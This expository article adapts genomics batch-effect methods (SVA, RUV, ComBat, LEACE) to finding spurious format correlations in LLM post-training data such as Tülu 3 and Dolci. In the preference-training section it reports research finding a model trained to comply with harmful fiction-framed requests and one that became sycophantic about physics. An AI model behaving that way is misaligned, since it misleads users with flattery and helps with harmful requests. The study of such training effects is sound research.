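Within each chunk, responses to LaTeX prompts and plain prompts contain code equally often. In the pooled data, responses to LaTeX prompts contain code more often, by 49.5 percentage points. The entire gap arises because 89% of the LaTeX prompts come from chunk A, where code is common, compared with 18% of the plain prompts. A model trained on the pooled data without chunk labels could learn this spurious association between LaTeX and code.

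The difference within a real chunk will rarely be exactly zero, so the developer needs to average the within-chunk differences. A standard choice is to weight each chunk by *n*₁*n*₀/(*n*₁ + *n*₀), where *n*₁ and *n*₀ are the numbers of LaTeX and plain prompts in it. Chunks with almost no prompts in one format then get little weight.

Suppose 90% of the LaTeX prompts and 40% of the plain prompts in chunk A had answers with code, which leaves the chunk's overall rate at 80%. The pooled difference would be 65.7 points. The weights are 80 for chunk A and 45 for chunk B, so the weighted average difference within chunks would be (80 × 50 + 45 × 0)/125 = 32 points. About half of the pooled association would then come from combining the chunks. The other half might be a quirk of how chunk A was built, or its LaTeX prompts might really need code more often. Someone would have to read examples to find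 out.

The comparison should use prompts with similar content. If chunk A held maths problems and chunk B held recipes, a model could use the subject to predict whether the response should contain code, and LaTeX would add little information.

Tülu 3's maths prompts would be a good place to try this test. The files are public, so anyone could count how often SymPy appears with and without LaTeX in NuminaMath and the other maths chunks.

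The comparison can't be made in some chunks. If every prompt in a chunk opens with the same statement, the chunk has no prompts without it to compare.

The test doesn't require a trained model, so developers can run it before training. TURF, Murray and colleagues' companion to SURF, instead starts from a failure in a trained model and traces it back to particular training data. If the gap between the pooled and within-chunk figures is large, developers can also use the same counts to calculate new weights for the examples.

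### What the tests miss

Without a column for questions about who invented what, the table of features wouldn't predict Tülu 3's denial that Franklin invented the lightning rod. A neural classifier that reads the raw text can use features nobody listed, but its accuracy doesn't show which ones it used. Genomics has separate methods for unrecorded factors.

Rare triggers are also easy to miss. Tülu 3's mixture has about 250 questions about false inventions. If kBET tested neighbourhoods at random and rejected every one centred on those questions, the rejection rate would rise by less than 0.03 percentage points. Variance shares have the same weakness. A yes-or-no feature present in a fraction *p* of prompts has variance *p*(1 − *p*), so one that marks these 250 prompts has about 1/900 the variance of one that marks half the mixture. Rescaling the columns removes this disadvantage, but it also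 gives hundreds of meaningless rare features equal weight.

Testing many features creates false alarms. With 2,000 format features and 10 behaviours there are 20,000 associations to test, and a 5% threshold would flag about 1,000 of them even if none were real. To limit false alarms when testing 50 components for batch effects, Büttner and colleagues controlled the false discovery rate, the expected proportion of false alarms among the results flagged. The usual procedure sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last rank *r* at which the p-value is no greater than 0.05*r*/*m*, and flags the first *r* results.

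This correction doesn't solve two problems that are common in post-training data. Many prompts in a chunk come from one template, so they are not independent observations and ordinary p-values come out too small. Also, with 100,000 prompts in each format, a difference between 10% and 10.5% is highly statistically significant but probably too small to matter. A developer should rank associations by size as well as significance, check the largest ones on examples that weren't used to find them, and then change the format of some prompts to see whether a trained model's responses change.

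## Finding factors that nobody recorded

A chunk label identifies the dataset an example came from, but a single dataset can contain several kinds of example. Tülu 3's questions about false inventions have the same label as thousands of other prompts that teach the model to push back. A dataset can combine several templates, text from more than one language model, or the work of annotators with different habits. Comparisons between chunks can miss all of these differences within a chunk.

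Genomics researchers have a similar problem, because the date a laboratory ran a sample is only a rough guide to what changed that day. They use methods that estimate hidden factors from the measurements themselves. Applying these methods to a post-training mixture is again only a proposal, but several tools built for language data serve a similar purpose and have already found unplanned correlations in real mixtures.

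### Surrogate variable analysis

Jeffrey Leek and John Storey introduced surrogate variable analysis (SVA) in 2007. It relies on the fact that a hidden factor, such as a bad reagent, usually shifts many genes together. The analyst declares the signal of interest, and the method looks for shared patterns in what is left:

1. For each gene, fit a regression that predicts its values from the declared signal, such as tumour or healthy.
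2. Subtract the predictions from the data, which leaves a table of residuals.
3. Decompose the residuals into principal components. Each component gives every sample a score.
4. Shuffle the residuals among the samples, separately for each gene, and decompose the shuffled table. Repeat this many times. A component counts as real if it explains a larger share of the variance than the corresponding component in, say, 95% of the shuffled tables.
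5. For each real component, find the genes most strongly associated with it. Decompose the original values of those genes and keep the component that best matches the one from the residuals. This is the surrogate variable.
6. Add the surrogate variables to the regression and fit it again.

Step 5 goes back to the original values because the residuals are uncorrelated with the declared signal by construction. If the bad reagent went into three-quarters of the tumours and a quarter of the healthy samples, a factor taken straight from the residuals would miss the reagent's correlation with tumour status.

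For a post-training mixture, the rows would be prompts, the columns would be format features, and the declared signal would be the topic and the intended behaviour. Suppose 60% of prompts answered with code use formal vocabulary. A formal prompt in that group has a residual of 0.4 for formality, and an informal one has −0.6. If the formal prompts also tend to have positive residuals for length, semicolons and a stock opening sentence, the decomposition will produce a component that combines these features. The prompts that score highest on that component may all come from one template.

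The developer would then add the surrogate variable to the regression and check whether formality is still associated with code. If the association disappears, it came from pooling prompts with different hidden origins, much as pooling two chunks can link LaTeX to code.

The shuffling test would detect some factors that are real but useless. The number of words in a prompt and the number of characters rise together by definition, so shuffling them separately breaks a link that no template caused, and the test would detect that link as a factor. Developers would have to remove redundant columns first or expect many such factors.

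In *Practical impacts of genomic data “cleaning” on biological discovery*, Jaffe, Hyde and colleagues (2015) successfully applied SVA to data from human stem cells that were developing into two kinds of early tissue. Before correction, the second principal component tracked the date the laboratory scanned each sample. SVA found 27 surrogate variables, and after the researchers removed them, the second component tracked tissue type instead.

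### Signal that the analyst forgot to declare

SVA cannot separate technical factors from biological ones that the analyst left out. In the stem-cell data, Jaffe and colleagues at first declared only each sample's treatment. The measured activity of *RPS4Y1*, a gene on the Y chromosome, was more than 256 times higher in cells from males, and SVA removed this difference entirely. The difference survived when the researchers added sex to the declared signal and reran the analysis.

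They got the same result for a gene that people can have zero, one or two copies of. Differences between cell lines also vanished. Some lines had failed to switch on a gene that the treatment normally activates, but after the correction they looked like the rest.

A developer applying SVA to a post-training mixture has many things to declare. For instance, Tülu 3's non-English prompts differ from the rest in many columns at once, so if the developer declared topic and behaviour but forgot language, SVA would probably return language as a hidden factor. This would do little harm if the developer only wanted a list of factors to inspect. But subtracting the factor from the data would over-correct, removing wanted signal along with the unwanted variation.

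Jaffe and colleagues also warn against subtracting the surrogate variables from the data and then running significance tests on the result. The p-values come out too small because the test doesn't account for the variance that the subtraction removed. The surrogate variables belong in the regression, as in step 6.

### Negative controls and replicates

Removal of unwanted variation (RUV) is a family of methods that reduces this danger by using measurements that should contain no signal. Take the model for a single gene from the beginning, but replace the known batch with an unknown factor *w*:

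*y* = *μ* + *βg* + *γw* + *ε*

A negative control is a gene that the biology of interest doesn't affect, so its *β* is zero and its values vary only with *w* and random error. The analyst decomposes only the negative controls' values, uses the leading components as estimates of *w*, and includes them in the regression for every other gene. Suitable controls include genes that are equally active in all the tissues under study and artificial RNA that the laboratory adds to each sample in a fixed amount.

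Another version uses replicates, which are repeated measurements of the same sample. Two replicates have the same *g*, so their difference is *γ*(*w*₁ − *w*₂) plus noise. Any pattern in these differences must come from the unwanted factor.

A negative control in text would be a feature that doesn't depend on what the prompt asks. Candidates include curly or straight quotation marks, one or two spaces after a full stop, and a blank line at the end. These mostly depend on the software that produced the text, but they can still fail as controls. Code needs straight quotation marks, so in a mixture with coding prompts, quotation mark style partly reflects content. A developer could test a candidate on prompts that all came from one known process, and reject it if it still varies with topic.

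The controls must also vary with the hidden factor. A template that adds numbered sub-questions but leaves spacing and punctuation alone would not change any of the features above, so RUV would not detect it.

Replicates are probably the better option for text, because the same request can appear in several formats. The best replicates would be problems that happen to occur in more than one chunk. A developer could also have a language model rewrite requests in the style of each chunk, but the model would add its own quirks to every version.

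### Correlating features of prompts and responses

SVA and RUV both start from a table of features that somebody chose. A sparse autoencoder can supply tens of thousands of features without anyone listing them. It is a small network that researchers train on the internal activity of a language model. For each token, the model computes a vector *x* of several thousand numbers. The autoencoder turns this into a longer vector *a* and then tries to rebuild *x* from it:

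*a* = *σ*(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁), *x̂* = *W*₂*a* + *b*₂

Here *σ* is a simple non-linear function, and training adjusts the weights so that *x̂* is close to *x* while nearly all the entries of *a* are zero. The entries are called features, and many of them respond to something recognisable, such as mentions of dogs.

In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used these features to search text for unexpected correlations. They ran each text through Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and used an autoencoder with 65,536 features to identify which features were active on at least one token. A language model had written short labels for most features by comparing passages that activated each one with passages that didn't.

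The researchers scored each pair of features by normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI(*i*, *j*) = ln[*p*(*i*, *j*) / (*p*(*i*)*p*(*j*))] / (−ln *p*(*i*, *j*))

The score is 1 if two features always occur together and 0 if they are independent. If each occurs in 10% of texts and they occur together in 8%, the score is ln 8 / −ln 0.08, or about 0.82. Most high scores are uninteresting because the features have related meanings, like "dog" and "pet", so the researchers kept only pairs whose labels had dissimilar meanings.

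They ran the search on 10,000 examples from Tülu 3's fine-tuning mixture. Prompt features for maths, lists and LaTeX correlated with a response feature for hope because many of the maths solutions ended with "I hope it is correct". Tülu 3's developers had told the language model that generated this data to use the phrase, though it is unclear whether they wanted Tülu 3 to learn it. Murray and colleagues found the correlation in more than 100,000 examples. When a prompt had parts numbered 1 and 2, the response contained the phrase 93% of the time.

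Jiang and colleagues then wrote new prompts to find out what triggered the phrase in the trained model. Tülu 3 used it most when a problem had several parts and featured a character, and sometimes used it even for coding problems. Meta's own assistant, built on the same pre-trained model, never used it. Murray and colleagues confirmed the cause by retraining the model on data without the phrase, after which the model no longer used it.

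The phrase is harmless, but a method that can find it without any labels could also find correlations that matter. Jiang and colleagues also gave a language model the same 10,000 examples in batches and asked for up to ten correlations in each batch. It missed the phrase. It was also unreliable when they planted correlations in 10,000 other texts. When 1% of the texts were in Croatian with lots of emojis, the language model found the connection in only one batch out of ten, though it found baseball rules written in slang in all ten. The autoencoder search found both planted correlations. The researchers mainly used Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is well behind today's models, so a current model might do much better.

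The search can only find correlations between features the autoencoder has. A smaller autoencoder with about 16,000 features recovered none of the planted correlations, probably because it often lacked the relevant features. None of its labels mentioned Croatian, for example. The researchers also narrowed the search by discarding features labeled as generic formatting or grammar. A developer looking for format triggers should keep those features, at least for prompts.

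Some of the correlations will be real but unimportant. In a general collection of text, question-and-answer features correlated with software features because the collection included many programming forum posts. Someone still has to read the examples and decide whether a correlation is a fault.

### Tracing a failure back to the data

Before tracing a failure, TURF (Tracing Unintended Responses via Features) uses a language model to describe each training prompt and each response with ten short attributes, such as "uses formal vocabulary". For Tülu 3's mixture, this produces about 9.4 million prompt attributes, which TURF groups into 25,000 clusters so that "informal tone" and "casual register" count as the same attribute.

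Murray and colleagues illustrate the next stage with a request to explain mergesort, a sorting algorithm, in ten words or fewer and without code. The model gave a long answer full of code. One language model lists ten attributes of the response without being told what was wrong with it. Another, which is told, picks the three that best explain the failure. When a single model did both steps, it tended to give unhelpful answers such as "didn't follow instructions".

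For each of the three attributes, TURF retrieves the 1,000 most similar response attributes in the training data. It then counts how often each prompt cluster occurs among the matching examples. The suspected trigger is the failed prompt's attribute with the highest cluster count. In the mergesort case, "mentions a programming concept" had 847 hits out of 1,000, and "mentions Python" had 312.

Two other searches explain faults in Tülu 3:

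| Behaviour in the response | Suspected trigger in the prompt | Hits out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Extensive code examples | Highly formal and elaborate vocabulary | 831 |
| Credits Ai2 with developing an AI model | Asks who created an AI model | 212 |

The raw counts are misleading because a common attribute gets many hits by chance. If the second cluster contains just the 220 prompts used to teach Tülu 3 who made it, 1,000 random examples would produce about 0.23 hits on average, so 212 hits is roughly 900 times the chance rate. If a fifth of the prompts in the mixture were formal, 831 hits would be only about four times the chance rate. TURF would be more informative if it divided each count by the number expected by chance.

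Breaking prompts into attributes was important. Murray and colleagues first converted each whole prompt into a single vector, but this mixed meaning with syntax. A formal request for a poem would probably have been near other poem requests, not near the formal coding prompts that caused the problem.

Some of the traced faults came from bad training data, not accidental correlations. For example, Tülu 3 sometimes answers a simple question with a short story, and its training data contains many examples of this. One response to a parent who wanted to get a child interested in reading begins with the title "Alex's Literary Adventure".

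TURF needs an observed failure to work from. It also covers only the fine-tuning data, so it can't find a fault that preference training introduced. A high count doesn't prove that the examples caused the failure; proving that requires retraining.

### Predicting the effects of preference training

Bhalla and colleagues tried to predict what a model would learn from preference data before training on it. They used Dolci, which has about 260,000 pairs of responses, one chosen and one rejected. The method again relies on a sparse autoencoder:

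1. Sort the autoencoder's features into groups that tend to be active together. This gave 814 groups.
2. Sort the response pairs into 512 clusters according to which features appear in either response, ignoring which response was the chosen one.
3. Score each pair on each feature group. The score is the number of features active only in the chosen response, minus the number active only in the rejected one, divided by the size of the group. Features active on 1% or less of a response's tokens don't count.
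4. For each combination of cluster and group, subtract the average score outside the cluster from the average score inside it.

If four of the ten features in a group are active only in the chosen response and one only in the rejected response, the score is (4 − 1)/10 = 0.3. If the score averages 0.25 inside a cluster and 0.05 outside it, the effect is 0.2. Subtracting the outside average is necessary because chosen responses may be longer, which would raise the score for many groups. Step 2 does not use the preference labels because clustering on them would make the result circular.

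The researchers then compared the predictions with how their Llama model's responses changed after preference training. The predicted changes in the feature groups explained most of the variation in the actual changes (*R*² = 0.9). A version that first grouped similar prompts and then predicted how the responses to them would change did less well (*R*² = 0.58), which Bhalla and colleagues attribute to the small size of many prompt groups.

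Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes a cluster of requests for fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. The chosen responses contained the scene, and the rejected ones were refusals. After training, the model wrote such stories enthusiastically. Other pairs rewarded compliance with harmful requests framed as fiction, and the trained model refused fewer harmful requests on standard safety tests.

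The method can also find changes that a general test misses. The model became sycophantic about physics, but its scores on standard sycophancy tests barely changed.

The *R*² of 0.9 comes from prompts in Dolci itself, so it doesn't measure how well the method predicts responses to the prompts that users write. A few large, general changes in tone or formatting could also produce a high *R*² even if many of the narrower predictions were wrong. The safety tests and the new prompts about physics and fan fiction are separate evidence that some specific predictions hold.

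Bhalla and colleagues' check for false alarms is weak. They split the data in half and kept an effect only if it had the same sign in both halves, but pure noise passes that test half the time. The 512 clusters and 814 feature groups form 416,768 combinations, so this check alone could let through many meaningless effects. Ranking effects by the smaller of their values in the two halves helps more. Neither step accounts for repeated templates, because alternate rows go into different halves and copies of one template can end up in both.

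The paper's main text and appendix also differ on which layer of the model the autoencoder read and what text the researchers trained it on, so the result is harder to reproduce. Goodfire sells a product that uses the method, so an independent replication would be particularly useful.

### Choosing between the methods

The methods differ in what a developer has to know in advance and in how they are likely to mislead:

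| Method | What the developer must supply | Likely false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| SVA | A table of features and a complete list of wanted signals | A wanted signal missing from the list |
| RUV | A table of features, and controls or replicates | A control that depends on content after all |
| Autoencoder correlation search | An autoencoder with labelled features | Two features that belong together |
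| TURF | A failed response and a description of what is wrong with it | An attribute that is common throughout the mixture |
| Prediction from preference pairs | Chosen and rejected responses, and an autoencoder | A pattern from one template repeated many times |

The autoencoder search is probably the best place to start with a new fine-tuning mixture, because it needs neither a list of suspected faults nor a model trained on the mixture. Bhalla and colleagues' method suits preference data. TURF is more useful once a model has been trained and someone, or a tool like SURF, has found a failure.

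SVA and RUV have the advantage of estimating a score for every example. A developer can include that score in a regression to see how much of a link between format and behaviour remains, whereas the language tools mostly return pairs of features or clusters for someone to read.

A developer could combine the two approaches by using autoencoder features as the columns for SVA. The table would then have tens of thousands of columns, as in a gene-expression study, and nobody would have to choose them. However, autoencoders often split one concept, such as bold text, into several features for different contexts. These features would vary together, so the shuffling test would count them as hidden factors.

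## Subtracting the batch: ComBat and its counterparts for text embeddings

The simplest way to correct a known batch effect is to subtract it. In batch centring, the analyst subtracts each gene's batch average from every reading of that gene in the batch, then adds back the gene's average over all the batches. If a gene averages 5 in Monday's samples and 7 in an equal number of Tuesday's, Monday's readings go up by 1 and Tuesday's go down by 1.

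Centring is safe only when batch and biology are not confounded. It also ignores differences in spread between batches, and the average of a small batch is unreliable.

Johnson, Li and Rabinovic introduced ComBat in 2007 mainly to handle small batches. According to their abstract, on Boston University's *‘Combatting’ Batch Effects When Combining Batches of Gene Expression Microarray Data*, existing methods often needed more than 25 samples per batch, while most studies were much smaller. *Removing Batch Effects in Analysis of Expression Microarray Data* (Chen, Grennan and colleagues, 2011) compared six correction programs and found that ComBat did best on most measures.

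### How ComBat works

For one gene in one batch, ComBat assumes that a reading is

*Y* = *α* + *Xβ* + *γ* + *δε*

Here *α* is the gene's overall average, *X* holds the declared properties of the sample, such as tumour or healthy, and *β* holds their effects. The batch shifts the reading by *γ* and multiplies the random error *ε*, which has standard deviation *σ*, by *δ*. Each gene has its own *γ* and *δ* in each batch.

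Tomo and Nakaki (2025), in *iComBat*, set out the calculation in three steps:

1. Estimate *α*, *β* and *σ* for each gene by regression and standardise the readings: *Z* = (*Y* − *α* − *Xβ*)/*σ*.
2. For each gene in each batch, calculate the average *γ̂* and the variance *δ̂*² of the standardised readings. Then pull both towards their typical values across all the genes in that batch, which gives *γ*′ and *δ*′².
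3. Remove the shift, undo the stretch and return to the original scale: *Y*′ = (*σ*/*δ*′)(*Z* − *γ*′) + *α* + *Xβ*.

Step 2 is the empirical Bayes step. It assumes that a batch affects most genes in similar ways, so the other genes show roughly how large a shift to expect. If the shifts in a batch have average *γ̄* and variance *τ*² across genes, and the batch has *n* samples, then

*γ*′ = (*nτ*²*γ̂* + *δ*′²*γ̄*) / (*nτ*² + *δ*′²)

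This is a weighted average of the gene's own shift and the typical shift. The gene's own shift counts for more when the batch is large or the readings are not very noisy. The variance has a similar formula:

*δ*′² = (*θ* + ½Σ(*Z* − *γ*′)²) / (*n*/2 + *λ* − 1)

The constants come from the average *a* and the variance *s*² of the genes' variances in that batch: *λ* = *a*²/*s*² + 2 and *θ* = *a*(*a*²/*s*² + 1). The estimates of each gene's batch mean and variance depend on each other, so the program updates them in turn until they stop changing.

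Suppose a gene has an overall average of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, and all the samples are of the same type. One batch has four readings: 10, 12, 14 and 16. Standardising gives 0, 2, 4 and 6, with an average of 3 and a variance of 6.67. Across all the genes in this batch, the shifts have an average of 1 and a variance of 1, and the variances have an average of 3 and a variance of 3. That makes *λ* = 5 and *θ* = 12. The two formulas then settle at

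*γ*′ = (4 × 1 × 3 + 4 × 1) / (4 × 1 + 4) = 2

*δ*′² = (12 + ½ × 24) / (2 + 5 − 1) = 4

| | Readings | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10, 12, 14, 16 | 13 |
| After centring | 7, 9, 11, 13 | 10 |
| After ComBat | 9, 10, 11, 12 | 10.5 |

ComBat halves the spread but moves the average only part of the way to 10, because with only four samples, some of this gene's unusually large shift is probably chance.

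Sometimes this correction is stronger than necessary. Zhang, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Alternative empirical Bayes models for adjusting for batch effects in genomic studies*, offer a version that corrects only the average, because batches can differ in spread for legitimate reasons. Patients, for instance, vary more than cells in a dish. They also point out that adding a batch changes the corrected values of all the old samples, so they choose one batch as a fixed reference and adjust the others to match it. Tomo and Nakaki instead store the estimates of *α*, *β* and *σ* from the old batches and use them to correct each new one.

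A developer could run ComBat on a table of format features from a post-training mixture, with chunks as batches. The mean-only version would probably suit text better, since conversations with real users ought to vary more than prompts from a template. A fixed reference batch would help when developers add chunks over time.

The empirical Bayes step would matter much less than it does in genomics. If the batch in the example had the same *δ*′² but 64,000 samples, about as many as NuminaMath has prompts, the estimated shift would be 2.9999 instead of 2. For a chunk of that size, ComBat is almost the same as centring and rescaling.

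ComBat also assumes that the random error follows a normal distribution, which is wrong for yes-or-no features. For LaTeX, each group's average is the share of its prompts that contain it. After subtracting that average, a prompt without LaTeX scores −0.23 if it comes from NuminaMath and −0.0007 if it comes from the other maths chunks. Both groups now average zero, but a reader can still tell from a score of −0.23 that the prompt came from NuminaMath.

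### Correcting embeddings

An embedding is a list of several hundred or more numbers that a neural network computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Embeddings also reflect format, language and source. They resemble gene-expression data more than a column recording LaTeX use does, because their numbers vary continuously and no single number means much.

Harmony, which Korsunsky and colleagues developed for single cells, corrects data of this kind. *A benchmark of batch-effect correction methods for single-cell RNA sequencing data* describes how it works. After reducing the data with PCA, Harmony sorts the cells into clusters, favouring clusters that mix several batches and allowing a cell to belong partly to more than one. Within each cluster, it compares each batch's centre with the overall centre and moves the cells to reduce the difference. It repeats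 the clustering and correction until the result is stable.

The correction can therefore differ from cluster to cluster. Suppose NuminaMath's prompts are 0.4 too high on one component among geometry problems but only 0.1 too high among algebra problems. A prompt that belongs 75% to geometry and 25% to algebra would move down by 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.325. Centring would subtract the same amount from every NuminaMath prompt. Researchers already use Harmony on embeddings of cell images, as in *Advancing morphological profiling with self-supervised learning through comparative insights into representation learning*, but using it on a post-training mixture is a proposal.

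The nearest method with published tests on text is least-squares concept erasure, from Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*. It removes a label, such as the source of a text, from an embedding *x*:

*r*(*x*) = *x* − *W*⁺*PW*(*x* − *μ*)

The formula first subtracts the average embedding *μ*. The matrix *W* then whitens the result, or rescales it so that it varies equally in every direction. *P* keeps only the part along directions in which the averages of the labelled groups differ, and *W*⁺ reverses the whitening. Subtracting this part from *x* makes the group averages equal. Belrose and colleagues proved that no other linear transformation with a constant term can do this with a smaller average squared change to the embeddings.

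Centring also makes the averages equal, but it needs the label of every text it corrects. LEACE needs labels only to fit the formula, so it can then process a user's prompt, which doesn't come from any chunk. But it deletes all variation along the directions it removes, including differences between texts in the same chunk. With *k* groups it removes at most *k* − 1 directions, or 18 for Tülu 3's 19 sources.

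### What LEACE guarantees

After LEACE, no linear classifier can recover the label. Such a classifier predicts from weighted sums of the numbers in an embedding. For any convex loss, including the usual ones, its average loss is at least as high as it would be if every embedding were replaced by its group's average. LEACE makes those averages equal, so the classifier can't do better than a constant guess.

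A nonlinear classifier may still identify the chunk after LEACE. Suppose two numbers in an embedding are each 1 or −1 equally often in both chunks, but are always equal in chunk A and always opposite in chunk B. Each number averages zero in both chunks, so LEACE changes nothing. But their product is 1 in chunk A and −1 in chunk B, which identifies the chunk every time.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the guarantee is also exact only for the data used to fit the formula. New texts will have slightly different averages.

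Retraining a classifier on embeddings corrected with LEACE can bring back some of the gender gap that the correction removed. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from embeddings of short biographies and then predicted each person's profession. Before erasure, the rate at which the classifier recognised members of a profession typically differed by 0.198 between men and women. Erasure reduced the gap to 0.084 and lowered accuracy only from 79.3% to 77.3%, but the gap rose to 0.158 when they retrained the classifier on the erased embeddings. A developer who tests a correction should therefore retrain whatever model uses the corrected data.

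### Removing source and language from documents

*The Medium Is Not the Message* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2025) applies LEACE to a problem much like the one a chunked mixture poses. When researchers pool texts from several sources and group them by similarity, the groups often reflect the source instead of the subject. Fan and colleagues tested ten embedding models before and after erasing information about source or language from the embeddings.

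One set of tests pooled newspaper articles, summaries of bills in the US Congress and presidential executive orders, each already labeled with one of 21 topics. The researchers sorted the embeddings into 21 clusters and measured purity, the share of documents that belong to the most common topic in their cluster.

Other tests paired summaries of the same court case from different sources or in different languages. Given one summary, the model had to find its partner in a pool that also contained unpaired summaries. Recall is the proportion of searches in which the partner ranked first. The table shows two of the ten models.

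| Task | Measure | MiniLM | E5-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster bills, orders and news by topic | Purity | 0.27 → 0.41 | 0.21 → 0.30 |
| Match LexisNexis and Wikipedia summaries | Recall | 0.23 → 0.31 | 0.21 → 0.38 |
| Match LexisNexis and Oyez summaries | Recall | 0.65 → 0.69 | 0.64 → 0.79 |
| Match German and Italian summaries | Recall | 0.00 → 0.02 | 0.18 → 0.83 |
| Match French and Italian summaries | Recall | 0.04 → 0.26 | 0.83 → 0.98 |

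All ten models improved on every clustering test, though one gain was only 0.001. The largest gains came from multilingual models such as E5-large, which could already represent the meaning of both languages but separated texts by language. MiniLM isn't multilingual, and removing the language label couldn't make it represent the meaning of both languages.

Recall improved more when the first principal component explained more of the variance in the original embeddings (a correlation of 0.79). In the German and French summaries, that component separated the two languages almost perfectly. A developer could therefore use the PCA plots described earlier to judge whether erasure is likely to help.

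Fan and colleagues checked for damage by applying formulas fitted on the political and legal texts to outside benchmarks for search and sentence similarity. Average scores did not fall. The result is reassuring, but the test was not hard, because each formula separated only two sources and so removed a single direction. Erasing the differences among 19 chunks could remove 18 directions, some of which would probably carry subject matter.

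Erasure didn't help with English news articles from dozens of outlets, many of which had only a handful of articles each. Fan and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which erasing language information had mixed results for multilingual search. They suggest that short queries may benefit less than whole documents, which could matter for post-training because many prompts are short.

### What ComBat leaves in brain-scan embeddings

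Clustering and search can improve even if a classifier can still identify the source. Tao, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings*, tested for leftover information directly. They used two neural networks, BrainLM and SwiFT, to compute embeddings of brain scans from several hospitals and universities, then trained classifiers to predict where each scan came from and whether the person had a diagnosis.

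The table gives the percentage of correct predictions before and after ComBat for ADHD-200, a collection of scans of children and adolescents with and without ADHD. The first two classifiers are linear and the support vector machine is nonlinear.

| Embedding | Classifier | Site | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrainLM | Linear discriminant | 94.3 → 28.5 | 66.7 → 65.8 |
| BrainLM | Logistic regression | 93.9 → 27.2 | 65.4 → 65.4 |
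| BrainLM | Support vector machine | 89.9 → 64.0 | 67.5 → 68.4 |
| SwiFT | Linear discriminant | 89.5 → 25.4 | 71.1 → 61.0 |
| SwiFT | Logistic regression | 88.6 → 31.1 | 70.2 → 60.1 |
| SwiFT | Support vector machine | 85.1 → 52.2 | 68.4 → 65.8 |

The largest of the nine sites supplied 214 of the 760 scans, so always guessing that site would be right about 28% of the time. After ComBat, the linear classifiers did little or no better than that, but the nonlinear classifier still identified the site more than half the time. On two other collections, its accuracy with BrainLM embeddings rose after correction, from 50.5% to 53.6% and from 60.8% to 67.0%.

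We would expect this from the formula, because ComBat adjusts the average and spread of each number separately. It therefore leaves relationships between numbers in place, such as the matching and opposite pairs in the LEACE example.

Tao and colleagues conclude that the correction left diagnosis predictions essentially unchanged, but the evidence for this is weak. About 64% of the people in ADHD-200 had no diagnosis, and most of the classifiers were barely more accurate than always predicting "no diagnosis", even before correction. The linear classifiers using SwiFT embeddings lost about ten points of accuracy after correction. Some of their earlier accuracy may have come from recognising the site, because two of the sites had scanned only people without a diagnosis.

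The nonlinear result is the important one for post-training. A language model is highly nonlinear, so it may be able to identify the chunk even when a linear classifier can't.

### Correcting the description leaves the text unchanged

When ComBat changes a gene-expression reading from 16 to 12, every later analysis can use 12. But in post-training, the model trains on the text, and correcting an embedding doesn't change the text it describes. After LEACE removes chunk information from the embedding of a NuminaMath prompt, the prompt still contains its LaTeX and the response still uses SymPy, so a model trained on them can still learn to connect the two, just as before.

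Biologists have a milder version of this problem. Harrar and Shaham (2026), in *Revisiting batch effect correction*, note that methods such as Harmony correct a compressed version of the data, so corrected measurements of individual genes are hard to recover. They trained a network to separate each sample from its batch and then reconstruct it as it would have been measured in another batch. The counterpart for text would be a language model that rewrites a prompt in another chunk's style, thereby changing the training data itself.

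One could also apply the correction inside the model. Belrose and colleagues used LEACE at every layer of trained language models to remove information about parts of speech. The prediction loss of a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions had no measurable effect. They suggested doing the same during fine-tuning but did not test it, and they warned that the model might learn to store the information in a nonlinear form. Parts of speech are essential to language, so the experiment doesn't show how much erasing a chunk's format would hurt performance.

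Corrected embeddings would still be useful for work on the mixture before training. The comparison of pooled and within-chunk correlations needs groups of prompts with similar content, and clusters based on ordinary embeddings may reproduce the chunks. Fan and colleagues' clustering results suggest that erasing chunk information from the embeddings first would give better groups. Their matching results suggest that this could also help find copies of the same problem in different templates. A developer could delete these duplicates or keep them as the replicates that RUV needs.

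A developer looking for format triggers should also keep the original embeddings, because the correction removes some of the differences that might reveal a trigger.

Developers also use embeddings to select training examples, for instance by choosing those most similar to a set of good ones. With ordinary embeddings, this could favour examples that merely share a template with the good ones. Selecting with corrected embeddings might avoid that. The correction would then affect what the model learns, but only by changing which texts are in the training mixture.

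## When chunk and content coincide

Batch corrections need some cases where batch and biology vary separately. Post-training mixtures have few such cases, because developers usually build a chunk to teach one behaviour on one kind of request. Murray and colleagues note that the data shows a behaviour occurring but seldom shows where it should stop. For example, Tülu 3's questions about false inventions show the model when to object but not when to accept the premise.

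### Complete confounding

Suppose a mixture has two chunks. One contains dangerous requests in a fixed template, and 95% of its responses are refusals. The other contains harmless requests in ordinary prose, and 5% of its responses are refusals. The developer wants to know how much of the difference in refusal rate comes from the danger of the requests and how much from the template.

Take the equation from the beginning, *y* = *μ* + *βg* + *γb* + *ε*, and let *g* be 1 for a dangerous request and *b* be 1 for the template. Every row then has *g* = *b*, as it did when all the tumours went through on Tuesday. If some values of *β* and *γ* fit the data, then *β* + *t* and *γ* − *t* fit equally well for any number *t*, because

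(*β* + *t*)*g* + (*γ* − *t*)*b* = *βg* + *γb* + *t*(*g* − *b*)

and the last term is zero in every row. Each *t* gives a different split between content and format, so infinitely many splits fit the data. Here are the refusal rates that three of the splits predict:

| Request | In the mixture? | Only content matters | Only format matters | Half each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, template | Yes | 95% | 95% | 95% |
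| Harmless, plain | Yes | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Harmless, template | No | 5% | 95% | 50% |
| Dangerous, plain | No | 95% | 5% | 50% |

The training loss is the same for all three, so which one a model learns depends on other things, such as what it learned about danger in pre-training.

Adding harmless requests in the template would solve the problem if the effects of content and format were additive. If 5% of the responses to these requests were refusals, the refusal rate for dangerous requests in plain prose would have to be 95 − 5 + 5 = 95%. But if the template matters only when a request is dangerous, this calculation fails and the developer needs examples of all four combinations of content and format.

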